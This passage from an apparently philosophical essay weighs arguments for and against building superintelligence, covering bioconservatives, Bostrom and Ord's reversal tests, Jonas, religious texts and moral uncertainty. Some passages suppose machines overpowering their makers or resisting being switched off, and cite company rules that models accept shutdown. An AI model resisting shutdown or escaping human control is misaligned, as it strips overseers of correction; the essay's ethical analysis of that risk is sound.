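Frick wants humanity to survive but leaves open what would count as survival. Bioconservatives are stricter, holding that people should not use technology to remake human nature or the human condition radically, even if the resulting beings would be healthier and cleverer. The physician Leon Kass, the philosophers Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the best-known arguments for this view from around 1997 to 2004, writing about cloning, genes and drugs. A superintelligence need not alter anyone's genes, so these arguments count against it only if they also apply to a superior machine, or to what such a machine would do to people.

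### Repugnance and finite life

Kass wrote *The Wisdom of Repugnance* in response to the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases revulsion expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. Our horror at incest, for example, doesn't depend on the genetic risks of inbreeding. Yuval Levin, in *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics* (The New Atlantis), agrees that such feelings are wise but concedes that they are not always reliable. In the 1970s, some people predicted that children conceived in a test tube would suffer severe psychological damage when they found out. Bostrom (2005) points out in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that this prediction was entirely wrong.

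This argument applies weakly to superintelligence. The revulsion Kass describes concerns bodies, sex and kinship, and few people feel anything like it about a data center. They might feel it about particular uses, such as copying the mind of a dead child, but humanity could ban those uses and still build superintelligence.

Kass also thinks that death is good for us. In First Things' *L’Chaim and Its Limits*, he describes four benefits of a limited life:

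- It keeps people interested. Kass doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games.
- It makes them serious, unlike Homer's immortal gods, whose passions never last.
- It deepens love and the sense of beauty, because we treasure what we know we will lose.
- It makes nobility possible, since someone who can't die can't give their life for anything.

Kass allows that learning and the best friendships might keep growing forever, and he sees nothing good in the death of a child. But he thinks most people lose their fresh view of the world with age, even if they stay healthy, so a society needs the old to make way for the young. This gives him a reason to object to life extension even if everyone is free to refuse it. Kass (2003) asks us to judge an ageless body by imagining a world in which everybody has one.

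If he is right, most of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's 2026 model are not worth having, and living people lose much less by forgoing superintelligence. But he is arguing against a cure for ageing, which ordinary biology might find in the Earthbound future E, and which people with a superintelligence could decide not to use. His argument reduces the loss from forgoing superintelligence but is not a reason to forgo it.

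### Sandel on gifts and mastery

Sandel, in *The Case Against Perfection*, is troubled by the "drive to mastery", the wish to remake nature, including ourselves, to suit our purposes. He thinks it makes us forget that our talents are partly a gift. He rejects some familiar objections to designing children and enhancing athletes. In his view, parents who choose a child's genes don't take that choice away from the child, since nobody chooses their own genes, and enhancement would give athletes an advantage no more unfair than natural talent does.

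Sandel's main example is parents, who love children whose qualities they didn't choose. He calls this attitude "openness to the unbidden", a phrase from the theologian William May. If people lost it, he expects they would become less humble and be held responsible for far more. A basketball coach, for example, could blame a player for being too short. Successful people would also feel they owed less to others, because they could no longer attribute their talents to luck.

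The point about parents does not apply to superintelligence, since nobody has to love a machine as it is. The point about luck might even favour superintelligence. Surgeons and bankers whom a machine outperformed would find it harder to believe that their talents entitled them to more than other people, though the machine's owners might still believe it of themselves. The objection to the drive to mastery applies much better, because someone with that drive would want a machine that can achieve almost any goal. But Sandel thinks that healing the sick honours nature, so his argument gives no reason to refuse a superintelligence's cures.

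In Center for Humane Technology's *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* (2025), Sandel concentrated on work. He argued that abundance produced by AI could deepen inequality, and the discussion covered what would happen to human dignity if nobody needed people's labour. Berggruen Institute's *Michael Sandel Interview in Project Syndicate* describes a conversation between Sandel and the economist Daron Acemoglu about whether democracy can endure in an age of AI, when inequality and market values already leave many citizens feeling excluded. These worries don't depend on the idea that life is a gift, and AI much weaker than superintelligence could make them come true.

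Kass agrees with Sandel about the attitude but thinks his argument is incomplete, because nature's gifts include smallpox and Alzheimer's disease. Gratitude for what we have is not enough to decide which parts of it to keep. We also need to know what is good about human life as it is. Likewise, superintelligence would certainly break with the world as we found it, but that is an objection only if it would destroy something worth keeping.

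### Whether people could walk away

Kass's own argument about mastery applies better to superintelligence than to any drug. He says that people who can achieve their goals without knowing which goals are good have not mastered anything, because whim or desire determines their goals. A superintelligence would give people the means to achieve almost any goal at once. It might also advise them on which goals to pursue, but if they couldn't judge the advice, they would be obeying the machine rather than mastering it.

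However, Kass worries less about machines than about drugs. He says that as long as a technology doesn't become part of our bodies and minds, we can in principle see how it affects us and stop using it. On this basis, a telephone is less worrying than a pill that lifts our mood, and an AI that stays on a screen should be less worrying too. But people might not know how a superintelligence had changed their thinking, and if they relied on it for food, medicine and government, they could hardly give it up. So Kass's reason for worrying less about external tools would not apply to superintelligence.

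He also predicted that complete technical control over human nature would turn man into "a contented cow", and pointed to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that nothing makes this inevitable, and that the people in the novel are the opposite of enhanced, since their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them. This is a good reply if people use technology to increase their own abilities, but it is less reassuring if only machines become more capable, because people could then become contented and idle without anyone having stunted them.

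### Habermas and Fukuyama on equal standing

Habermas worried in *The Future of Human Nature* that people who knew their parents had chosen their genes might no longer feel that their lives were their own. He also feared for the "essentially symmetrical relations between free and equal human beings", in a passage Bostrom quotes, because parents who design a child have a kind of power over her that she can never have over them.

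Bostrom answers that a child whose parents chose her genes has as much choice as if she had got them by chance, and more if the changes made her healthier or more talented. That seems right about genes, partly because parents choose them only once, whereas a superintelligence could keep making choices for people. Suppose it arranged everyone's education, work and friendships for their own good, and understood them far better than they understood it. They might be happy with the results, but it would have determined much of how they lived. Even if it left them alone, their independence would depend on its decision to do so. Habermas's argument about parents therefore applies well to superintelligence.

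In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama argued that all human beings share an essential quality, which he called Factor X, that gives them a higher moral status than the rest of nature. According to Bostrom, Fukuyama seemed to fear that enhanced people would destroy the principle of equal dignity, and that infants, disabled people or anyone without enhancements would lose some of their moral status.

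In one way, a machine threatens this principle less than an enhanced aristocracy would. If only humans have Factor X, a superintelligence has no claim to outrank them. The threat is greater if human rights are based on intelligence, since a superintelligence would be far more intelligent than any human. But Factor X only gives people an answer to bad arguments for treating them as inferior, and would not stop a machine powerful enough to ignore their rights.

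### Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity

Bostrom thinks posthumans, people whom technology has taken far beyond present human limits, could have dignity in both of its usual senses. The first is moral status, a right to basic respect. Bostrom denies that its supply is fixed. Western societies have extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and he sees no reason why giving it to posthumans would require taking it from anyone else. The second is excellence of character, which already varies greatly among people and which posthumans might have more of than any of us. He adds that a hunter-gatherer might think us posthuman already, yet reading, cities and hospitals have not made us less worthy of respect.

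Critics of genetic enhancement also warned that posthumans might enslave or slaughter everyone else. Bostrom replies that peaceful societies already contain people of very different abilities. The tallest 90% of the population could kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. He expects enhanced and ordinary people to overlap, with no sharp line to divide them into two sides.

A superintelligence would not overlap with anyone, and Bostrom treats it as a special case. If a single being could take over the planet, he says, its creator has a duty to make sure the being is humane. Even in 2005, while defending posthumans, he argued that a programmer who wants to launch a supposedly friendly superintelligence should have to make a strong case that doing so is safer than the alternative.

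### Agar on moderate and radical enhancement

Sandel quotes the philosopher Nicholas Agar's early defence of a "liberal eugenics", in which the state stays neutral and parents decide, but Agar later argued for limits. He accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what people can already reach, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond them. He argues that much of what we value depends on having roughly human abilities. We can admire a great marathon runner because we know what running is like, but we would have as little in common with someone who could run the distance in five minutes as with a car.

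A superintelligence could leave human abilities as they are, so Agar's argument doesn't directly oppose it. The argument might even support superintelligence, since machines could make scientific discoveries that people would otherwise have to enhance themselves radically to make. But if we apply Agar's distinction between moderate and radical enhancement to machines, AI close to human ability is moderate and superintelligence is radical. People can often follow moderate AI's work and build on it, but Alpöge's unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests how much harder that becomes as AI improves. On this version of Agar's view, humanity should keep moderate AI and forgo superintelligence.

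Agar has recently made a different argument about AI. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, March 2025) accepts that superintelligence is possible but argues that films have made it too fascinating. People can worry about only so much, and the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films may distract them from climate change. Someone could accept this claim about how much attention the danger deserves and still think that a safe superintelligence would deprive us of something we value.

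### The reversal test

Critics have long suspected that bioconservatives just prefer what they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check. It begins with evidence that people often favour an option merely because they already have it. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose between six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a much more reliable supply than the other. In each group, about 60% preferred the service they had, and fewer than 6% preferred the service the other group had.

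Bostrom and Ord apply the test when someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, such as human intelligence. They ask whether it would be good to reduce it. A person who thinks both changes would be bad must believe that the present level is better than any level close to it. That would be surprising, because only a few of the possible levels can be best in this way. Unless the person can explain why the present level is one of them, we should suspect a bias towards the status quo.

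Kass's argument about death does poorly on this test. The President's Council on Bioethics, which he chaired, once asked whether people already live too long if very long lives are worth less. It said that it would not want to shorten lives but didn't consider the present lifespan ideal either, and it took the question no further. Elsewhere, Kass gives a reason for something like the present span: a good life covers about three generations, long enough to grow up, raise children and then help one's grandchildren. But if people had children at 40, three generations would take 120 years.

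To apply the test to superintelligence, suppose that all the intelligence now available to humanity, in brains and computers, equals 100 and that superintelligence would raise it to 10,000. The table shows three kinds of opponent.

| Opponent's view | Is 90 better than 100? | Is 110 better than 100? | Is 10,000 better than 100? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity already has too much AI | Yes | No | No | Passes |
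| A little more intelligence would help | No | Yes | No | Passes |
| The present level is right | No | No | No | Must explain why |

Someone who wants to return to the world of 2010 passes in the first way. Bostrom and Ord allow that Sandel may pass in the same way, since he seems to think parents should control their children less than they do now. The second opponent claims only that the best level is below 10,000, not that it is the present level. Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that their test is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. So people can welcome better schools and more capable medical software but reject superintelligence without having anything to explain.

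There is also a simpler way to pass the reversal test. The number of machines that far exceed the best humans at nearly everything is already zero, and it can't go any lower. Zero could be the best number without any coincidence, as it is for nuclear wars.

### The double reversal test

In Bostrom and Ord's second test, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Nearly everyone would use it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make people cleverer than ever. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise now, it would have been good to use the gene therapy even without the poison.

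Suppose that people respond to the poison by building an AI. The poison lowers the available intelligence from 100 to 90, the AI restores it to 100, and it rises to 110 when the poison disappears. This supports a modest amount of AI, but 110 is far below superintelligence. Bostrom and Ord extend the argument by imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by another remedy and recovery, and ask at which point anyone should refuse.

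In this version, all the extra intelligence belongs to machines rather than to people, as it does in theirs. After n rounds, the total is 100 + 10n, and people's share of it is 10/(10 + n), which is one half after ten rounds and one tenth after ninety. At some point, the machines may be able to overpower the people they were meant to help, which gives people a good reason to stop there.

Reversing the remedy is also much less absurd when the remedy is an AI. In the original story, people could return to their old level of intelligence only by damaging their brains, which may be why we refuse so quickly. Switching off an AI need not injure anyone, and if people could no longer do it safely, that would be a reason not to have built it.

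### Transition costs, risk and attachment

Opponents of a change can accept that the present level is not the best and still object to the disruption of changing it. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might do well to keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. They reply that the disruption happens only once, while the benefits of greater intelligence are permanent. This is convincing when the disruption is a new school curriculum, but if superintelligence went badly, the harm could be permanent too.

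Another objection is that the change might turn out terribly. Bostrom and Ord say that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit, and that cleverer people would be better at dealing with dangers such as pandemics. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or science, so it would have underestimated the benefits. But this tribe would be making itself cleverer. Creating superintelligence is more like a tribe creating humans as a separate species and living alongside them. Given how humans have treated the other apes, that tribe should probably refuse.

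Cohen disagrees with Bostrom and Ord more deeply because he is attached to what exists. They allow that people who grow fond of a mug may be rational to keep it, but they think that someone making an ethical judgement should do more than report what they like. Cohen defends his bias openly, so he could agree that human intelligence is not at its best level and still not want to replace the people who have it. The reversal test doesn't refute him, because it assumes that only the goodness of the results matters. He also wouldn't have to poison the water, since brain damage is not something valuable that he wants to keep.

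### A permanent bar on changing human nature

Unlike the bioconservatives, Bostrom argues in his paper on existential risk that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biological nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". He reasons that what we value doesn't depend on belonging to a particular species, so our descendants might change into something much better. Williams and Cohen would reject that premise. The reversal tests don't support such a strong claim, because they suggest at most that some change would be an improvement, not that the improvement would be vast.

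Forgoing superintelligence is also a different choice from leaving human nature alone. People in E could still use gene therapy to become healthier and cleverer over thousands of years, unless that proved impossible without superintelligence. This would avoid the catastrophe Bostrom describes, though Kass would strongly object to the enhancement. And a bioconservative who cared only about human bodies and families could accept a superintelligence that left both alone.

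## Moral humility, Jonas and religious teaching on making a superior being

Bostrom and Ord used their *Australopithecus* tribe to suggest that people who can't foresee the results of a change may underestimate its benefits. The philosopher Hans Jonas, by contrast, thought that people should hold back when their power to act far exceeds their power to foresee and judge the results. An argument like his can imply that building superintelligence is wrong even if the good future G would be wonderful.

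### Jonas on power and foresight

Jonas (1972) argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that older ethics dealt with people who shared the same present. People needed no science to follow rules such as "love thy neighbor", because the results of an act usually came soon and nearby. But the effects of modern technology spread across the planet, build on one another and may be irreversible. Our ability to predict them also lags behind our ability to cause them. Jonas had ecology, ageing, drugs and genes in mind. He reused much of the essay in his main book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979.

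Jonas proposed a new duty, to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". Kant's test asks whether everyone could act on the same rule without contradiction. Jonas pointed out that a generation could, without contradiction, choose its own happiness even if that meant having no successors, so the duty to keep humanity going needs another basis. That basis can't be total welfare, because Jonas thought the duty would hold even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness.

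Jonas also gave bad forecasts priority over good ones. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains the method behind this rule. Jonas believed that we know what we don't want much sooner than what we want, so we can learn what we value in human life by imagining how a technology could ruin it. For example, someone who recoils from *Brave New World* learns that they care about more than contentment. Few people naturally fear for strangers who will live centuries from now, so Jonas thought we have a duty to imagine such disasters and let the thought of them move us.

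Jonas's strictest rule is that nobody may ever make humanity's existence or its essence "a stake in the hazards of action". The word "essence" extends the rule beyond extinction to a future in which people are happy but have lost what made their lives genuinely human. Their satisfaction would be no excuse. According to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas thought that if our descendants did not protest at losing their dignity, their silence would be "the gravest accusation" against us, since we might have shaped their wishes.

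Jonas held that a statesman may risk a nation's existence to save it from a terrible fate, but not to win it a splendid future. Someone who builds superintelligence for the sake of abundance takes the second kind of risk, with all of humanity at stake.

### When both choices are gambles

Jonas's rules give a clear answer only if forgoing superintelligence is safe. Suppose that the Earthbound future E carries a 1% risk of extinction per century, and that launching superintelligence carries a single 5% risk but removes every other danger if it succeeds. Forgoing it then gives humanity a better chance of surviving the next five centuries, and launching it gives a better chance of surviving any longer period. Giving priority to bad forecasts doesn't decide between them, because both choices have a bad forecast. Dinneen notes that Jonas is generally thought to have laid the theoretical foundation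 for the precautionary principle, whose critics often make the same objection.

A defender could reply that the rule covers only dangers people create, not asteroids, but that would be an odd restriction for someone whose main concern is that humanity should continue. A better reply is that we have good evidence about asteroids, which humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, but none about superintelligence. However, much of the risk in E would come from new weapons and engineered diseases, which have hardly any track record either.

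The basis of the duty is also uncertain. Jonas admitted that he could not prove that humanity ought to exist. In his book, he argued that living things have purposes, and that having purposes is plainly better than having none. Dinneen points to a note in which Jonas concedes that this argument "exploits a spontaneous preference". A strict negative utilitarian doesn't share that preference, so has no reason to accept the conclusion.

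### Low value and forbidden means

Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity's existence and Häggström's demand for consent limit what people may do to reach G. Neither implies that G is worth less than people suppose, and only a claim about G's value would make the loss from forgoing superintelligence smaller. People can therefore accept either limit while admitting that the loss is enormous. Similarly, a doctor who could find a cure only by experimenting on prisoners against their will should refuse, but her refusal does not make the cure worth any less to her patients.

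Jonas also made claims about value, though more tentatively. If the population stays constant, longer lives leave room for fewer births. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years instead of 73, there would be about a nineteenth as many births, and people under 18 would fall from a quarter of the population to little more than 1%. Jonas thought nothing could replace the fresh eyes of children, though he said he was raising a question, not answering one. His worry is also less serious in G, where people could settle other worlds and have more children.

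Jonas was more definite about work. The Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch hoped that machines would remove all drudgery, so that people's jobs and hobbies would be the same. Jonas replied that people would then know that what they were doing "does not really matter", much like the citizens in Suits's vision. If Jonas is right, G is worth less than it seems, whatever the risks of reaching it.

A limit on action may still depend on a theory of value, because most people who accept such limits think they give way when enough is at stake. Suppose someone thinks it wrong to impose a 10% risk of extinction unless the expected gain is at least a million times the expected loss. The answer then depends on whose gains count:

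- If only living people count, Bostrom's 2026 figures make the gain about 300 times the loss, so the launch is wrong.
- On the total view, the gain is about 10³⁷ times the loss, so the launch is permissible.

On the total view, the value of 10⁵² good lives would outweigh almost any limit that can be outweighed at all. Someone who grants that so many lives are at stake and still refuses the gamble must therefore treat the limit as absolute, or nearly so. But an absolute limit forbids a launch with a one-in-a-trillion risk of disaster just as firmly as one with a 50% risk.

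### Catholic and Jewish texts on artificial minds

Jonas wondered whether any ethics could cope with modern technology without a sense of the sacred, which alone imposes an "unqualified veto". But he thought ethics could no longer rely on faith. Religious texts about artificial minds are less absolute than his remark suggests.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two of its departments, describes intelligence as a gift and an essential part of how God created humans in his image. It cites the biblical call to "till" and "keep" the earth, which suggests that people may develop what they have received but must look after it. According to 9colonne's *The Vatican speaks out artificial intelligence must serve not replace humanity*, the note holds that people should not regard AI as a person, deify it or use it to replace human relationships, and should use it "only as a complementary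 tool to human intelligence".

The Vatican does not forbid AI above some level of ability, though it is hard to see how a machine that did nearly everything better than people could remain merely complementary. It asks people to judge each application by whether it promotes human dignity and the common good, and a cure for cancer would easily pass. It also accepts that the effects of AI may be unpredictable at first, and calls for every level of society to respond as those effects become clearer. Jonas would probably object that the response to superintelligence might come too late.

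The denial that AI is a person also affects the value of G. If it applies to every future machine, digital minds would not count as people. On the total view, the loss from forgoing superintelligence would still be enormous, because it would include the biological humans who would have lived in other galaxies.

Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed the *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers. The date places AI within the Church's tradition of teaching on labour and social justice.

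In an older Jewish story, from the Talmud's tractate Sanhedrin, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him. When the man cannot answer, Rabbi Zeira tells him to return to dust. The text does not condemn Rava for making him. Centuries later, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether such a being could count towards the ten people needed for public prayer. He concluded that it could not, reasoning that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed the man if he could have counted.

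The story therefore permits making an artificial being and gives it a low status, but it is a poor guide to superintelligence. Rava's man was inferior to his maker and could not hold even a simple conversation, which today's chatbots can do. Neither the Talmud nor Ashkenazi had to address a being that could out-argue the rabbi and might resist being returned to dust.

### Respect for what people did not make

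People who don't believe in God can also feel reluctant to remake the world. In *On green*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores an attitude he names after one of the five colours in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Green stands for nature, tradition and a readiness to receive the world without trying to control it. Carlsmith contrasts it with "deep atheism", a basic distrust of nature and intelligence. A deep atheist thinks nothing in the universe is looking after us, and so will want the right people to take control of the future.

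Carlsmith considers how people devoted to other ideals might explain green away. Someone who prizes knowledge may see it as caution about complicated systems, and someone who prizes morality may see it as respect for other creatures. If green were only caution, the reason for restraint would disappear once people understood those systems well enough. A reader commenting on *On green* objects that treating green as a means to some further goal misses its point, which is to stop striving and look at the redwoods.

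On a view like this, E may have a value that the earlier calculations leave out. Cohen's bias towards existing things mainly concerns what people already value, but someone with a green attitude might respect a distant galaxy as it is and object to turning it into fuel for computers. That would reduce the loss from leaving the galaxy alone, though nobody has a good way to measure by how much. The attitude also needs some way to distinguish things that deserve this respect, such as redwoods, from things that don't, such as smallpox. Kass found the same difficulty in Sandel's idea of life as a gift.

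Green does not fit easily with a permanent ban either, because preventing every future generation from building something is itself an ambitious attempt to control the future.

### Two companies on human control

Some AI companies, by contrast, prioritize protecting human control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Under their proposal, companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

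This is a limit on action. Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they neither think that G is worth little nor propose to forgo superintelligence. In a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman said that the limits can rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow. The commitment will be hard to judge until keeping it requires stopping while a rival continues.

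Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct similarly ranks human control above its models' capability, autonomy and completion of tasks (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. These requirements restrict how a superintelligence may act, but not whether Microsoft may build one. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

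OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Such a regime could destroy the freedom that human control is supposed to protect. Jonas faced the same problem with ecology, and considered whether only a well-meaning tyranny could make people consume less. Dinneen reads those passages as another use of fear, meant to persuade people to change while they can still do so freely.

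### Whether humility supports a permanent refusal

People who distrust their own foresight should hesitate to decide for everyone who will ever live. Humility therefore seems to count against both building superintelligence now and permanently forgoing it. But a launch may be irreversible, while each generation can reconsider a refusal. If the ignorance is temporary, humility supports waiting until research removes it.

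Moral humility supports a permanent refusal only if some of the ignorance is permanent. Altman and Brockman give a reason to think so when they write that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. Researchers can test whether a safeguard works on machines they understand, but people might never be able to judge the decisions of a mind so far above their own. Even this might change if people in E slowly became cleverer, so the most humble policy is probably to keep refusing while the ignorance lasts, without promising to refuse forever.

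Waiting also has victims, such as a ten-year-old with a fatal disease that only superintelligence could cure. Jonas took patients' claims seriously, and thought that relieving them of distressing symptoms seemed "unequivocally beneficial". A defender of the limit can tell the child's parents that she has no right to a cure that others could obtain only by endangering everyone. That is a good answer if the chance of killing everyone is one in ten, but it is much harder to accept if the chance is one in a trillion, because the launch would then cause less than 0.01 expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive.

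## Choosing when unsure which theory of value is right

People can be as unsure of their values as of their forecasts. Someone might think nothing is lost when possible people never exist, yet have a 1% credence (degree of belief) that the total view is right. Whether that credence should affect their choice about superintelligence depends on how people ought to decide when they don't know which theory of value is true, and philosophers disagree about that too.

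### How a small credence takes over

In *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) explore a rule that treats uncertainty about value like uncertainty about facts. For each option, a person multiplies the value each theory assigns it by her credence in that theory, then adds up the results. She picks the option with the highest total. People who lock their bikes reason in much the same way, because theft is unlikely on any given day but would be much worse than the trouble of turning a key.

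Suppose someone has 99% credence in a person-affecting view, which opposes building superintelligence because a failed launch could kill everyone alive, or roughly 10¹⁰ people. She has 1% credence in the total view, which favours building it for the sake of 10⁵² future lives. (For simplicity, the bad future is extinction, and both figures leave out the odds of success.) If a life counts the same on both theories, building is better than forgoing by

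0.01 × 10⁵² − 0.99 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 10⁵⁰

The total view would win at any credence above about 10⁻⁴².

Greaves and Ord get a similar result from much smaller numbers. They suppose that humanity could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population on each planet and lives half as good. To make this possible, people alive at the start would lose 10% of their quality of life for a century. The gain from settlement on the total view is then a hundred million times the loss on a person-affecting view. As the number of possible settlers grows, the gain on the total view grows without limit, while the loss on person-affecting, average and variable-value views never exceeds a fixed amount.

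Critical-level views are an exception, because their stakes grow as fast as the total view's. Equal credence in the total view and a view with critical level c works like a single view with critical level c/2. If lives in the good future G have a welfare of 10, as in the earlier example, this combination favours forgoing superintelligence when c is above 20. Greaves and Ord also leave out theories that cannot rank every pair of outcomes, so their result does not cover the incomparability that Rabinowicz defends.

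### The same arithmetic against building

A theory can offset the total view only if, on that theory, the future gets worse without limit as it gets larger. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory other than critical-level views meets this condition, but they do not discuss suffering-focused ethics. A view that gives suffering enough extra weight meets it if the share of miserable people stays the same as the future grows.

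Suppose that one being in ten billion is miserable in G, which makes 10⁴² miserable lives, and that on a suffering-focused view each of these outweighs 10¹² happy ones. If this view and the total view agree on the value of a happy life, building superintelligence is as bad on the suffering-focused view as losing about 10⁵⁴ happy lives. That loss is a hundred times the gain from building it on the total view, so a credence of just over 0.01% in the suffering-focused view is enough to cancel a 1% credence in the total view.

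We could instead scale the two theories so that a miserable life is equally bad on both. Each happy life would then count as 10⁻¹² of a unit on the suffering-focused view, and that view's opposition would shrink to about 10⁴² units.

| What the two theories agree on | Total view's stake | Suffering-focused view's stake | Better choice at 1% credence in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of a happy life | 10⁵² for building | 10⁵⁴ against | Forgo |
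| The badness of a miserable life | 10⁵² for building | 10⁴² against | Build |

The suffering-focused view ranks futures the same way in both rows. The rows differ only in the exchange rate between the theories, and neither theory determines what that rate should be.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) describes the same problem for the average view. If the average and total views agree about worlds with one person, the total view decides almost every real choice, whereas the average view does if they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

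Some exchange rates are more natural than others. The total view and a person-affecting view can assign the same value to improving the life of someone already alive, and differ only on whether future people count. The first calculation, in which 1% credence in the total view decides the choice, is therefore harder to dismiss than either row of the table.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance normalisation. Their method rescales the theories so that each one's values have the same variance, a standard measure of how spread out values are, and then multiplies by credence. This is meant to give two theories equal influence if a person finds them equally likely.

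If the only options are to build or to forgo, and we equalise the spread of each theory's values across these two, the options differ in value by the same amount on every theory. Building then scores 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98 compared with forgoing, so humanity should forgo superintelligence. The 10⁵² lives don't affect the result, because this method selects whichever option is favoured by theories with more than half the total credence.

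Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this narrow version, partly because it doesn't let some decisions matter more than others within a theory. They would instead equalise each theory's average variance over all the choices a person might have faced. Superintelligence can then be exceptionally important on the total view, but only up to a point, because an enormous stake also raises that theory's average variance. If this choice had a one in 10,000 chance of arising and its two options counted equally, the gap between their values couldn't exceed 200 standard deviations (the square root of the average variance), however many lives were at stake.

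With 1% credence, the total view therefore contributes at most 2 standard deviations. That would outweigh a gap of one standard deviation on the person-affecting view, but not a gap of ten. Risking the lives of everyone on Earth is surely exceptional on a person-affecting view too, so forgoing superintelligence is probably the better choice on the broad version as well.

One objection to variance normalisation is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If little is at stake according to a theory, inflating its stakes misrepresents it. Gustafsson also argues, in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person finds at all likely.

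### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a lone delegate is worth winning over. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

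In this case, 99 delegates represent the person-affecting view and one represents the total view. If they can only build superintelligence or forgo it permanently, they vote 99 to 1 to forgo it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model the bargaining mathematically and get a stranger result. In their simplest case, if λ is the chance of building, the bargain maximises

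λ^0.01 × (1 − λ)^0.99

This is highest when λ is 1%, so humanity should hold a lottery with a 1% chance of building. A charity donor can avoid such lotteries by dividing the money, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations in proportion to credence. The decision to build a superintelligence can't be divided in this way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that a good theory would rate a lottery as highly as a real compromise.

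The delegates can compromise if humanity also has the option of forgoing superintelligence for 150 years and then reconsidering. Everyone now alive would normally be dead by then, so the 99 delegates lose nothing by accepting this delay instead of a permanent ban. At Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies recede beyond reach, the other delegate gives up only about three parts in 100 million of humanity's potential, instead of nearly all of it, so all 100 should vote for the delay. However, the people alive in 150 years would have the same reason to postpone again, so the lone delegate would want some assurance that the delay will end.

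The parliament's main defect is that its decisions can form a cycle. With three equally likely theories, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord regard something like this as almost unavoidable if a method is to prevent unlikely theories with huge stakes from determining the decision.

### Acting on the likeliest theory

A simpler rule is to act on the theory one finds most likely. Someone with 99% credence in the person-affecting view would then forgo superintelligence. But suppose she divides that credence equally among 110 versions of the view. Each version has a credence of 0.9%, so the total view, at 1%, becomes the theory she finds most likely. Under the rule, she should build superintelligence even though she is 99% sure that doing so is wrong.

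She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, since all 110 versions oppose building. But under both rules, the size of the stakes makes no difference. If she were 51% sure that launching was slightly better than forgoing and 49% sure that it was enormously worse, she would have to launch under either rule. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, reject both rules and argue that the stakes should count as well as the probabilities.

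### Tiny chances of vast stakes

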